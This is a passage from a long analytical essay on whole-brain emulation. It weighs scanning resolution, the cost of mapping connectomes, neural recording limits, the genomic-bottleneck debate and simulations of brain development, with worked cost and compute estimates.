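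Stronger fields also cause problems. The scanner has to use higher-frequency radio waves, whose shorter wavelength makes some parts of the brain look falsely bright or dark, and the head absorbs more of their energy. Boulant and colleagues handled both problems by sending carefully shaped pulses through several transmitters at once. The magnets also take years to build. According to *Commissioning of the Iseult CEA 11.7 T whole-body MRI*, the French and German leaders endorsed Iseult in 2004, and it first reached full field in 2019. The first living volunteers went into it in 2023.

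A living head also moves. Each heartbeat shifts it by about 0.15 millimetres, and each breath shifts it by about 0.35, which is more than the width of Lüsebrink's voxels. Stucht, Danishad and colleagues (2015), in *Highest Resolution In Vivo Human Brain MRI Using Prospective Motion Correction*, also list swallowing and changes in muscle tone as causes of movement. Lüsebrink's volunteer had taken part in several hundred MRI experiments and was known for lying still. Even so, he bit on a mouthpiece made to fit his teeth, and a camera tracked a marker on it 80 times a second so that the scanner could follow his head. Boulant's team had no such correction, and movement spoiled about two-thirds of their high-resolution scans. Serger and colleagues corrected for movement by having the scanner itself measure the head's position about 20 times a second. These corrections treat the head as a rigid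 object, but the brain also pulses slightly with the flow of blood. This pulsing seems not to matter at 0.25 millimetres but could ruin a much finer scan.

### Did living scans keep sharpening?

Kurzweil's 2005 forecast assumed that brain scans would sharpen exponentially, but scans of living brains over the past decade give this little support. If the volume of the smallest voxel had halved every two years, its width would have fallen from 0.25 millimetres in 2017 to 0.1 millimetres by 2025. Edlow and colleagues had to scan a dead brain for 100 hours to reach that resolution.

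By 2025, researchers had achieved a resolution of about 0.18 millimetres with the help of software. Taken at face value, this means the smallest volume a scan could resolve halved about every five and a half years. If that pace continued, scans of living brains would reach the roadmap's resolution around 2260. This estimate relies on only two data points, but the physics suggests the true date is later or never, because scan time rises with the sixth power of resolution.

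Scans of living brains have improved more in speed than in resolution. *Motion-Correction Enabled Ultra-High Resolution In-Vivo 7T-MRI of the Brain* (Federau and Gallichan, 2016) reported a 42-minute scan with 0.38-millimetre voxels. Ten years later, Serger and colleagues made the same type of image, with voxels of half the volume, in about an eighth of the time. This is an advance for medicine, because patients can't lie still for hours, but it does little to help anyone copy a brain.

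A voxel that averages hundreds of neurons cannot show how those neurons are connected, and the wiring is what makes one patch of cortex compute something different from its neighbour. This undermines the possible defence that Kurzweil needed to learn only what each region does and that this may not require seeing synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom avoided the problem by planning to slice a dead brain. The slow progress of MRI is therefore a reason to doubt Kurzweil's approach but has almost no bearing on theirs.

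### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

After death, scan time and movement no longer limit imaging, but the signal is still weak. Edlow and colleagues fitted a receiver tightly around the bare brain of a 58-year-old woman and scanned it for four days. They note that other laboratories have reached resolutions of 0.035 to 0.075 millimetres in small blocks of tissue. Researchers still need an electron microscope to see synapses.

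The largest human sample at that resolution is H01, which Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) describe in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Surgeons removed it from a patient's temporal lobe to reach the source of epileptic seizures beneath it. Its roughly 57,000 cells include 16,000 neurons, about 32,000 glia (cells that support neurons) and 8,000 blood vessel cells. The images take up 1.4 petabytes. The team found that a typical neuron receives weak connections from thousands of others, but rare inputs make as many as 50 synapses onto a single neuron.

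Software generated most of the map without human correction. When the team first released the data, people had proofread only 104 cells, according to Google Research's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex*. H01 is therefore good evidence that a laboratory can image human cortex in enough detail, but much weaker evidence that anyone can turn the images into an accurate wiring diagram.

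H01 came from living tissue that surgeons could pass directly to a laboratory, but a whole brain becomes available only after death, when its fine structure has begun to decay. The brain that Edlow and colleagues scanned went into preservative 14 hours after the woman died. A team planning a copy would have to preserve the brain much sooner, and evenly throughout.

### Multiplying by a million

Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* describes H01 as one-millionth of a brain. A million such samples would contain 150 trillion synapses, the usual estimate for a human brain, but only 16 billion neurons instead of 86 billion, because H01 has none of the cerebellum's closely packed cells. The raw images would fill 1.4 zettabytes (1.4 billion terabytes). At $20 per terabyte of disk storage, one copy would cost $28 billion. The 128-fold compression that worked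 on other electron microscope images would reduce this to about $220 million, so storage need not be the obstacle.

Imaging is harder. It took a year for H01. A modern 91-beam microscope, at the best speed it can sustain, covers about six cubic millimetres a year, so one machine would need about 170,000 years to image a whole brain. Finishing in ten years would require 17,000 machines. At $10 million each, the top of the usual price range, they would cost $170 billion, excluding running costs.

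For the labour, suppose that a person needs 3.5 hours to proofread each neuron:

86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ hours ≈ 150 million person-years

At $10 an hour, that comes to $3 trillion. The assumption is also optimistic for cortex, where experts estimate that the local part of one mouse axon takes about 40 hours. If software reduced the work on human tissue 84-fold, as Google's PATHFINDER did in its test, 1.8 million person-years would remain, with wages of about $36 billion. This lower estimate depends almost entirely on software performance that other laboratories have yet to confirm. Human axons can also run from the brain far down the spinal cord.

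A human brain project could check only a sample of synapses by hand and would have to trust the software for the rest. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that, at 1,000 connections per person per day, validating part of a fly's brain would have taken more than 230 working years. At the same rate, checking 150 trillion human synapses would take about 600 million working years.

E11 Bio's protein barcodes, one of the promising methods for the mouse, would also be impractical in humans. They depend on viruses that infect neurons while the animal is alive, so the method could not be used on the brain of a person who had already died, and few people would accept the injections beforehand.

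### Dalrymple's plan for faster scanning

David Dalrymple, who gave up his worm project in 2012, later proposed a plan that he thought might produce uploads (emulations of particular people) before 2040 with unlimited funding. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (davidad is his online handle) is a written debate on the plan with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the organiser. Much of the debate is about what the scan has to capture.

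Dalrymple sets out a standard argument for ignoring most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. Chemicals diffuse too slowly to carry signals that fast across anything wider than the gap at a synapse. The other signals that matter must therefore be electrical, and in the brain a voltage can exist only across a membrane. On this argument, thinking depends on membranes and synapses, so a scan can leave out gene regulation and the cell's internal tubes.

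Dalrymple thinks people are wrong to assume that the shapes of the membranes are enough. Proteins in the membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones, start and end spikes, and release transmitters. He bets that at least dozens of kinds of these proteins behave differently enough to matter. A useful scan would have to show how much of each kind every stretch of membrane contains. He gave about a 70% chance that these proteins would be a blocker, and about a 30% chance that glia would be.

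The standard argument is sound for a thought that lasts a second, but weaker for a person who has to learn, get tired or change mood, because slower chemistry governs these processes. Even over one second, the level of a slow chemical can determine how strongly a neuron responds, so a modeller who leaves out the chemical's dynamics still has to know its level. Some of the worm's neuropeptides are chemicals of this kind.

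The protein requirement affects which scanner the project can use. One of Dalrymple's questioners cites researcher Logan Collins's estimate that a synchrotron could X-ray a whole human brain in about a year. At that rate, it would scan a block the size of H01 every 32 seconds and, if the images were as detailed as H01's, produce 44 terabytes of data a second. So far, teams have reached such fine resolution with X-rays only in much smaller blocks. X-rays also distinguish very few labels, so a synchrotron would be enough only if cells' behavior could be inferred from shape alone, perhaps including the size of each synapse.

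Expansion microscopy uses visible light, so it can distinguish many colours. A laboratory could stain the swollen tissue with one set of labels, wash them out and repeat the process with another. It could also try to attach several dyes to one molecule so that each protein has its own colour code. However, repeated washing may damage the tissue, and Dalrymple, who said chemistry was his weakness, was unsure how plausible the colour codes were. The project would have to choose between a fast scan with few molecular details and a slow one with many, and improving the scanners would not settle which it needs.

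Another participant thought the deeper danger was failing to connect the scans to living biology. A team might keep adjusting its model until it fitted the data, without learning whether the scan, the simulation or the biology was at fault. Dalrymple suggested practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish. Researchers could record all the activity in an organoid, slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recordings. The weakness of this test is that an organoid has no behaviour to compare with the model's, only patterns of activity. With a worm, a team could check whether the copy remembered where to find food.

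### How many neurons can researchers record?

Dalrymple's test needs recordings as well as scans. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years over five decades.

Growth has been faster since then. Zanichelli and colleagues compare how many neurons could be recorded at once in 2008 and in 2025. Electrodes went from a few hundred to several thousand, a roughly tenfold increase that implies a doubling time of about five years. Calcium imaging went from a few thousand to about a million in mice, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Voltage imaging, which can show single spikes, went from hundreds to tens of thousands.

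| Trend | Starting point | Doubling time | Year it reaches 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording's | a few hundred neurons in 2011 | 7 years | about 2210 |
| Electrodes since 2008 | about 5,000 in 2025 | 5 years | about 2145 |
| Calcium imaging since 2008 | a million in 2025 | 2 years | about 2058 |

The dates in the table are simple extrapolations, and the last one gives little reason for optimism. The largest mouse recordings are too slow to show individual spikes and reach only the outermost tissue, while human cortex is two to four millimetres thick and most of the brain lies deeper. Calcium imaging grew quickly because microscopes covered more of the surface they could already image. Once they have covered all of it, the trend will stop unless somebody finds a way to image deeper tissue. Researchers also have to make the neurons produce the glowing sensor, usually by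 altering their genes, which they can't simply do to a healthy person.

Functional MRI covers the whole living human brain, but it measures blood oxygen in large groups of cells. In *Human fMRI at 11.7T*, Obriot, Amor and colleagues (2026) report the first whole-brain functional scans with the Iseult scanner, in four people. The voxels were 1.2 millimetres across, and each image took 2.12 seconds, about 2,000 times as long as a spike. At the neuron density measured in H01, each voxel of cortex averages over about 28,000 neurons. In the first attempts, with other volunteers, the team couldn't find even the best-known pattern of resting brain activity, partly because vibrations disturbed the magnetic field.

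### What physics allows

Marblestone and colleagues (2013), in *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, asked what would prevent researchers from recording every neuron in a mouse's brain at millisecond resolution. They concluded that every existing method would have to improve by orders of magnitude:

- An electrode can separate the signals of only a few nearby neurons, so a whole brain would need an enormous number of electrodes, which push tissue aside.
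- Brain tissue scatters visible light, so a microscope outside the brain loses detail with depth.
- MRI depends on water molecules, which drift about and recover from each radio pulse too slowly to follow spikes.
- Molecules that write a cell's activity into DNA would need no wires, but the enzymes that do the writing work at irregular speeds, which blurs the timing.

One way round the depth problem is to put tiny recorders inside the brain. *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience* (Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues, 2013) estimated that such devices were five to ten years away. It predicted that within about five years manufacturers could fit 10,000 transistors on a chip the size of a cell, under 0.01 millimetres across. Each chip would have to use less than ten nanowatts to have any chance of getting enough power without overheating the cells around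 it.

Even ten nanowatts per chip would be far too much for a human brain. One chip for each of its 86 billion neurons would produce 860 watts of heat in total, while the brain normally produces about 20. To add at most one watt, each chip would have to run on about a hundredth of a nanowatt.

Dean and colleagues thought getting the data out of the brain was perhaps the greatest difficulty. Reporting only whether each neuron had fired, every millisecond, would take 86 trillion bits a second. They wrote that known radio and optical links would not scale to billions of devices. Marblestone and colleagues found that radio needs too much power at high data rates. They found that infrared light or ultrasound might do better, because many beams can carry separate messages through different parts of the tissue, but either would still require far more efficient electronics. Dean's ten-year period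 ended in 2023, and the progress that Zanichelli and colleagues report since then has come from denser probes and better microscopes.

### Why recording may fall further behind mapping

A team that maps a dead brain can divide it into blocks, send them to a thousand microscopes and take ten years. If one block's images are poor, the rest of the map is still usable. Recording has to happen in a living brain, inside one skull, with limits on heat, light and how much tissue the instruments displace.

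Zanichelli and colleagues likewise expect single-cell recording in larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future, even as maps of those brains become feasible. If an emulation needed recordings of every human neuron, those recordings would almost certainly be the last input to become available.

Modelling a human brain may not require recording every living neuron. If modellers could predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and proteins, they would have to record only enough living cells to learn the rule. How much work this saves depends on how varied neurons are. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the human brain has only a few hundred types of cell, that cells of the same type behave much alike, and that a cell's shape reveals its type. If there were 500 types and researchers measured 100 living cells of each, they would need 50,000 recordings,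 a large but ordinary programme for several laboratories. Measuring the connections between types would take longer because there are 250,000 possible pairings, though many types never connect.

Dalrymple doubts that shape is enough, because learning changes the number of receptors at individual synapses. Two cells of the same type and shape could therefore store different memories. An ordinary electron microscope map is sufficient if a synapse's size closely reflects its strength. Otherwise, the scan must also label receptors at 150 trillion synapses.

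The evidence from animals is mixed. Wiring was a good guide to what the fly's motion-detecting cells do once modellers also had a known task and a recording, but it was a poor guide to what the worm's neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge.

Researchers could test the idea without a whole human brain by using an animal whose neurons have been both recorded and mapped. They would withhold the recordings of some cells, predict those cells' responses from structure and molecules, and compare the predictions with the recordings. The MICrONS mouse already provides thousands of suitable neurons, although its map has few molecular labels and most of its axons still need proofreading. A rule that worked across several species would be a reasonable candidate for human tissue, but researchers would still need to check it on living human cells,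 because a rule learned from mice could miss properties unique to human neurons.

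## Growing a brain from its genome, and the limit set by developmental biology

If a program could grow the brain's 150 trillion synapses from the genome, nobody would need to scan them. Because the genome is short, some forecasters have concluded that the brain's design must be fairly simple, and that engineers could work it out sooner than one would expect from the complexity of its wiring.

### A short genome and a long list of connections

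DNA has four chemical letters, so each position, or base pair, can store 2 bits. The human genome therefore holds at most

3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes

Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits. With the high estimate of 7,000 synapses per neuron, a list that names the target of every synapse needs

6 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2.7 petabytes

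With 600 trillion synapses, the list is 3.5 million times as long as the genome. With the more usual figure of 150 trillion, it is about 870,000 times as long. The order of a neuron's 7,000 targets carries no information, so leaving it out saves about 11 bits per synapse. If every target were also among the nearest million neurons, each synapse would need only about 9 bits. Even then, the list for 600 trillion synapses would need more than 800,000 times the genome's capacity.

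The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. His 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, puts it at a factor of a million or more, although its round numbers (10¹⁴ synapses at 37 bits each) give about 600,000. The bottleneck does not affect every animal. The table below uses genome sizes of about 180 million base pairs for the fly and 2.7 billion for the mouse, and its synapse counts are rough.

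| Animal | Genome, in bits | List of connections, in bits | List ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁴ | 0.0003 |
| Fruit fly | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 5 |
| Mouse | 5.4 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹² | 1,300 |
| Human | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 million |

The worm's genome could hold its wiring list thousands of times over. The human wiring list is about 3,000 times as long as the mouse's, yet the human genome is only 15% larger. The human brain must therefore grow bigger mostly through rules that the mouse also has, applied to more cells or for longer.

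### Kurzweil's million lines of code

Kurzweil used the genome's small size to estimate how much software a brain needs. Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reports the calculation, which Kurzweil gave in a talk at the 2010 Singularity Summit. The genome has six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Removing repetition shrinks this to about 50 million. Kurzweil assigned half of that to the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. Terry Sejnowski, who heads a computational neurobiology lab at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough. An earlier version of the argument, in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, estimated the useful part of the whole genome at only 23 million bytes.

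The compression is doubtful. Kurzweil relied on repeated sequences such as ALU, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times in the genome, but its copies have collected different mutations, so a program that restores the exact genome has to store the differences too. *mRNABench*, a 2025 paper on software that predicts the properties of RNA, cites earlier findings that DNA and RNA compress far less than ordinary language. Still, the argument hardly depends on compression, because even the uncompressed 775 megabytes are far less than 2.7 petabytes.

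PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked the first premise instead. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he denied that the genome contains the brain's design. He argued that it contains molecular tools, along with regulatory sequences that make cells respond to their surroundings. The brain forms as billions of cells divide and affect one another, and biologists understand only a small fraction of those interactions. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. On his account, deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating all of development.

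One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he estimated would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's compressed code. RHEB helps to control how cells multiply by activating one larger group of proteins and inhibiting another. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the others. They could not have deduced it from RHEB's sequence.

Kurzweil answered that he had expected the brain's basic principles to be clear within two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed using the genome to work them out. He had cited the genome as one of several reasons to think the brain's design is less complex than his critics supposed. He granted that the route from genome to brain is complicated, but argued that the genome still limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He also argued that the design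 is repetitive, saying that the cerebellum repeats a module with four types of neuron about ten billion times and the cortex repeats a more complex one about a billion times.

Myers (2010) was unpersuaded, and argued in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that the information in a seed does not limit how much the grown result can contain, because the process of growth keeps adding more. Counting the transistors in a processor, for example, does not reveal how much information is in the operating systems and games it runs. Cortical neurons of one type may look alike, but each has its own shape and connections, which the genome does not specify. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post on the dispute, added that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment, because the body is part of that environment and shapes the brain as it grows.

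### What survives of each argument

Kurzweil used "complex" to mean the length of the shortest description that would produce a brain, while Myers mostly meant the difficulty of finding out how that description works.

In the first sense, Kurzweil is largely right. A process that follows fixed rules can produce something that looks intricate, but it adds no information to what it started with. The features that all healthy human brains share can therefore contain only as much information as the genome, the rest of the egg, and the regular features of the womb and the outside world provide. The processor comparison fails here because programmers write games and load them from outside, but nobody loads a wiring diagram into an embryo. The comparison works better for what a person learns after birth, which Kurzweil had already excluded.

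Random events in the embryo add information by making each neuron slightly different, and a description of one particular brain would have to include the results. But any similar set of random results would do for growing a working brain that isn't meant to copy a particular person's. Identical twins start with nearly the same genome and end up with different wiring, yet both can think. Myers's point about the individuality of neurons is therefore a strong objection to growing a copy of a particular person's brain, but a much weaker one to growing an ordinary human brain.

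Myers is right about the second sense, which matters more for a forecast. A description is short only relative to the machine that reads it. A cell reads the genome using chemistry it already has, but a programmer would have to write that chemistry as software, and Kurzweil's million lines don't include it. A short description can also be extremely hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different files of 25 million bytes, far too many to search. Evolution has already found a genome that works, so engineers don't have to search for one, but they still have to discover what each part of it does.

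That discovery is very different from reading the sequence. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* observes that the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to decode as the first, which made the genome project an ideal case for exponential technology. Myers also listed protein folding, or predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, among the unsolved first steps. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this for single proteins in 2020. Myers's prediction that no computer would derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence by 2020 still held, because shape alone does not determine when a cell makes the protein or how the protein changes a growing tissue.

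### Rules for wiring

If the genome cannot list the connections, it must encode rules for making them. In Zador's simplest example, the single rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire any number of neurons into a grid, although the grid would not do anything interesting. More useful rules rely on molecules on the cell surface. A growing fibre can follow these molecules towards its target and connect only to cells that carry the right ones, so one rule works for millions of cells.

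Such rules have to be good enough to produce specific behaviour, because many animals can do a great deal before they have had time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In each generation, the animals that survive pass on their wiring rules. Zador concludes that evolution did much of what engineers now do by training artificial networks on data.

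He also suggests that a small genome may be an advantage, because it has no room for solutions that fit only one situation, so evolution has to find rules that apply widely. As evidence that animals aren't forced to have small genomes, he mentions the marbled lungfish, whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. But a human genome 40 times as large would still be almost 90,000 times too small to hold the list of connections, so the lungfish doesn't show that evolution could have avoided the bottleneck.

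The arithmetic also does not show how much of the brain's ability is innate. A small genome would make just as much sense if much of the brain learned from scratch and the genome supplied little more than the brain's layout and learning rules.

### Generating a large network from a small one

Zador and his colleagues tested whether a short set of rules could produce a network that works before it has learned anything. Their paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), used two artificial networks. The large one does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The small one represents the genome and calculates the strength of each connection in the large one.

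The large network for the digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers. Each of its neurons received a label of ten binary digits, loosely comparable to the set of molecules on a real neuron's surface. The small network took the labels of two neurons, 20 binary digits in all, and returned the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produced the large network.

Training alternated between the two:

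1. The large network practised the task briefly, which changed its connections.
2. The small network learned to reproduce the changed connections as closely as it could.
3. The small network generated a new set of connections, and these became the starting point for the next round.

After 500 rounds, the team tested a newly generated large network, which had no training of its own, on images it had never seen. A random network would get 10% right on either of the image tasks below.

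| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Correct before learning | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the generated connections for the digit task, the score fell to chance, so the small network had encoded more than the right mix of strong and weak connections. The method also worked for the video game BeamRider. Even when compressed about 3,500-fold, a network with 3.3 million parameters played nearly as well from its first game as a trained one.

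In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as sliding on its back. Networks generated at 4.9-fold compression made the cheetah run conventionally, and they adapted faster than ordinary networks when the team increased gravity by half. This supports Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours solutions that apply widely.

Other results support it less well. A small network that had learned handwritten digits gave the large one no advantage in recognising clothes, and slightly slowed its learning. In the photograph task, a generated network started with a higher score but improved no faster than a random one would from the same score. When the task changed from photographs to pictures of house numbers, the generated network learned as quickly as one that had inherited all the original connections, although it had inherited only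 1/92 as many values.

These compression ratios are about a thousandth of the human genome's. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the gap might close in larger networks, because the labels need only one more binary digit each time the number of neurons doubles. No one knows whether performance would hold up at a compression of several million. The method also searched for a network that was easy to compress rather than compressing an existing one, so a team with a finished connectome could not assume that such a short set of rules would reproduce it.

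The team acknowledges that the experiment does not simulate development. The small network produces every connection at once, and no cell divides, moves or sends out a fibre. The trained connections also feed back into the "genome", whereas an animal's experience does not rewrite its genes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version that is a little closer to biology. It sets the probability of a connection between each pair of cell types, then draws connections at random from those probabilities, so one genome yields many different networks. This version beat the original method at high compression, but the paper still lists larger networks as future work.

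### Networks that grow from one cell

Other researchers have simulated the growth without the compression. Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023), in *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs*, grew networks from a single artificial neuron. Every neuron runs a copy of the same program, just as every cell in a body carries the same DNA. In each cycle, the neurons exchange information with their neighbours and update their internal states. The program then determines from each neuron's state whether it should produce another neuron, and sets the strength of each connection based on the states of the two neurons it joins. An evolutionary search keeps the programs whose finished networks perform best.

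One such program grew a network of ten neurons and 33 connections in four cycles, and the network could balance a pole on a moving cart. Another grew 16 neurons that could often land a simulated spacecraft, though not reliably enough to count as solving the task. A second version started from a fixed set of input and output neurons and grew 32 more, for a total of 106. This network read simplified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. The network with 98 neurons scored 93%, so growing for longer did not help, and the team wants future programs to learn when to stop.

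The program that grew the pole-balancing network has 162 adjustable numbers, but the network has only 33 connections, so this "genome" is larger than a list of the connections would be. The program could become smaller than such a list if it grew a larger network, because its size stays the same however long it runs. So far, though, Shuvaev and colleagues have achieved compression without growing the network, while Najarro and colleagues have grown networks but not from a compressed genome. A human embryo does both and produces about a billion times as many neurons as Najarro's largest network has.

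*Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (2019) drew more on embryonic development. It also began with one computational cell, but then arranged the connections using rules based on how the mammalian visual system develops. This produced a pooling layer, in which each unit combines signals from one patch of the layer below. Engineers normally design this arrangement by hand.

In principle, engineers could search for their own growth rules and ignore biology. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes guiding the search through the stages of animal evolution, from movement to tool use, and gives a calculation to show why stages help. Finding the right combination of 20 yes-or-no choices can take about a million attempts. If four intermediate goals divide the search into five stages of four choices each, it takes at most 5 × 16, or 80, attempts. This reduction depends on knowing the right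 intermediate goals, and the evolutionary record of them is incomplete.

### What developmental biologists can supply

A model of real growth needs measurements at several ages, and the worm again has the most complete set. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (2021), Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues used electron microscopes to map the brains of eight genetically identical worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. The number of synapses grew from about 1,300 to 8,000, while the brain kept its overall shape. Nearly every fibre was in place at hatching, and most later synapses formed where two cells already touched.

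A growth model should reproduce several regularities found in developing worms. Two neurons with a larger area of contact were more likely to form a new connection. Neurons that had many connections at hatching gained more inputs than others. Worms rarely removed a connection, although removal is an important part of early development in mammals. The connections that differ between adult worms were mostly weak and contained only 16% of the synapses. The worm's genome has ample room for a complete wiring list, so this variation suggests that even a tiny nervous system grows by rules and leaves some details to chance or experience.

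The maps begin too late to explain how the genome builds a nervous system, because the embryo has already laid out the fibres by the time the worm hatches. Other researchers have looked for traces of that earlier process in the wiring. *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization* (Pathak, Chatterjee and Sinha, 2020) found that worm neurons are more likely to connect if they form a left-right pair, arise at about the same time, have fibres of similar length or descend from the same parent cells. For synapses, being a left-right pair mattered most.

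Several groups have turned such preferences into models that add connections step by step. *Homophilic wiring principles underpin neuronal network topology in vitro* reviews examples from the worm to the human. A worm model that used the known birth times of neurons found that the penalty on long connections grows as the body lengthens. A human model matched brain scans better when it included the brain's changing shape and which regions use similar genes. These statistical rules are useful for predicting what sort of network will result, but not which molecule makes one fibre turn left. The models are also limited by gaps in the maps. *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes*, which fits a model to Witvliet's eight worms, had to leave out electrical synapses.

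For mammals, the best new data describe cells more than wiring. In November 2025 the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network, a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health, published first drafts of atlases of the developing mouse and human brain. These atlases record which genes are active in individual cells at successive ages, so biologists can see when each type of cell appears and infer which types it probably came from. They usually can't follow a cell as it develops, because the measurement destroys it. The atlases also show which genes are active together, but this is much weaker information than knowing what would happen if one of them were switched off.

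Wiring data for young mammals are scarcer. *Gaining Insight Into the Neuronal Circuitry of the Developing Brain* (Leitch, 2021) describes a study that followed inhibitory circuits in the cortex of growing mice, using 13 samples from birth to the equivalent of young adulthood. The study is a good start, but it covers only one type of circuit in one region, and only after birth, when most of the cortex's neurons are already in place.

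### From an atlas to a program that runs

A program that grows a brain has to calculate what each cell will do next. For every type of cell, it needs rules for how the active genes and outside signals change the activity of other genes, and for when the result makes the cell divide, move, specialise or die. It must also include the forces between cells, since a growing brain folds and pushes its cells about. It needs rules for how the tip of a nerve fibre responds to each mixture of guiding molecules, how strongly each pair of surface molecules binds, and how electrical activity strengthens some of the new connections and removes others. Najarro's program leaves out that last stage and grows the same network whatever signals the neurons receive.

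Biologists know many examples of each of these processes, but nobody has a complete set of quantitative rules for any animal's brain. This is true even for the worm, whose full sequence of cell divisions has been public since 1983 and whose genome has been public since 1998. In *Raising the Connectome*, Alicea (2020) used this knowledge to trace how the worm's cells acquire their identities and become a working circuit, in order to inform future models. Nobody has yet written a program that grows the worm's nervous system from its genome.

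To work out the missing rules of brain development, researchers have to change genes and signals, individually and in combination, and observe how the tissue responds. This is slow even in mice. For human brains, they have to rely on donated tissue and organoids, which have no body or normal blood supply. More funding would allow more of these experiments, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any budget.

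The cost in computing is impossible to state without knowing the necessary level of detail, though two invented cases give a range. Suppose that it is enough to track 20,000 genes in each of the roughly 170 billion cells of a newborn's brain, including glia, at 50 operations per gene per minute. Forty weeks of growth would then take

1.7 × 10¹¹ cells × 10⁶ operations per minute × 4 × 10⁵ minutes ≈ 7 × 10²² operations

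Colossus, as it was in 2024, could do this in about 11 minutes at its peak speed, although storing the gene activity would take nearly twice its memory. The computation should take even less time than that, because the embryo has far fewer cells for most of its development.

If growth depends on the concentration of every small molecule in every part of each cell, one update takes about 10²¹ operations, according to the 2008 roadmap's estimate for an adult brain. Colossus would need almost eight years to simulate 40 weeks of growth with one update per second, and about 77,000 years with the 10,000 updates per second that the roadmap assumes.

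A project would have to run the program many times to correct its rules. A thousand runs of the faster version would take about eight days, but a thousand runs of the eight-year version are not feasible. Computing could therefore become the limiting input if growth depends on fine chemistry. But biologists would have to discover the rules of growth before anyone could run them, and if the faster version is enough, the lack of a theory of development would be almost the only obstacle.

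### A newborn brain still has to grow up

Kurzweil and his critics agree that successfully growing a brain from its genome would produce something like a newborn's brain. Kurzweil told the 2010 audience, according to Ganapati, that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone had trained it and filled it with knowledge. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* goes further and treats experience as part of how the brain is built. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth perception needs both eyes, the systems that control movement need practice against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language.

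Zador illustrates the same division between innate ability and learning with young rats, which begin to form an internal map the first time they leave the nest. The ability to make maps is therefore innate, but each map depends on the place. Humans perhaps rely on this kind of learning for longer than any other animal. A brain grown from its genome would therefore need a simulated or robotic body, and surroundings regular enough to learn from.

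Simulating the body takes little computing power compared with simulating a brain through childhood. If moving data between chips did not slow it down, Colossus could simulate 20 years with spiking neurons in two and a half months to two years. With ion channels, it would take 2,000 years. Running faster than real time also creates a problem that no computer can solve alone, because a child learns to speak from other people. To a brain running at ten times real time, a word that takes a human parent one second to say would seem to last ten seconds.

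Simulating childhood is also the only full test of the growth rules. A wrong rule for how cells divide might show up early, as a brain of the wrong size. But a slightly wrong rule for how synapses change with use might produce a normal-looking newborn that never learns to talk, and the team would find out only after simulating several years of its life.

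## AI that borrows principles from the brain without a scan

Borrowing principles is the only form of brain copying that has produced widely used machines, so its history shows which inputs engineers had to wait for.

### From the cat's visual cortex to image recognition

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, then at Johns Hopkins University, published recordings from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They showed the cats spots and bars of light while an electrode recorded the spikes of one neuron at a time. By 1962 they had described two kinds of cell. A simple cell fires when an edge of one orientation appears at one place. A complex cell also responds to one orientation but keeps firing if the edge shifts slightly. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same orientation at neighbouring places.

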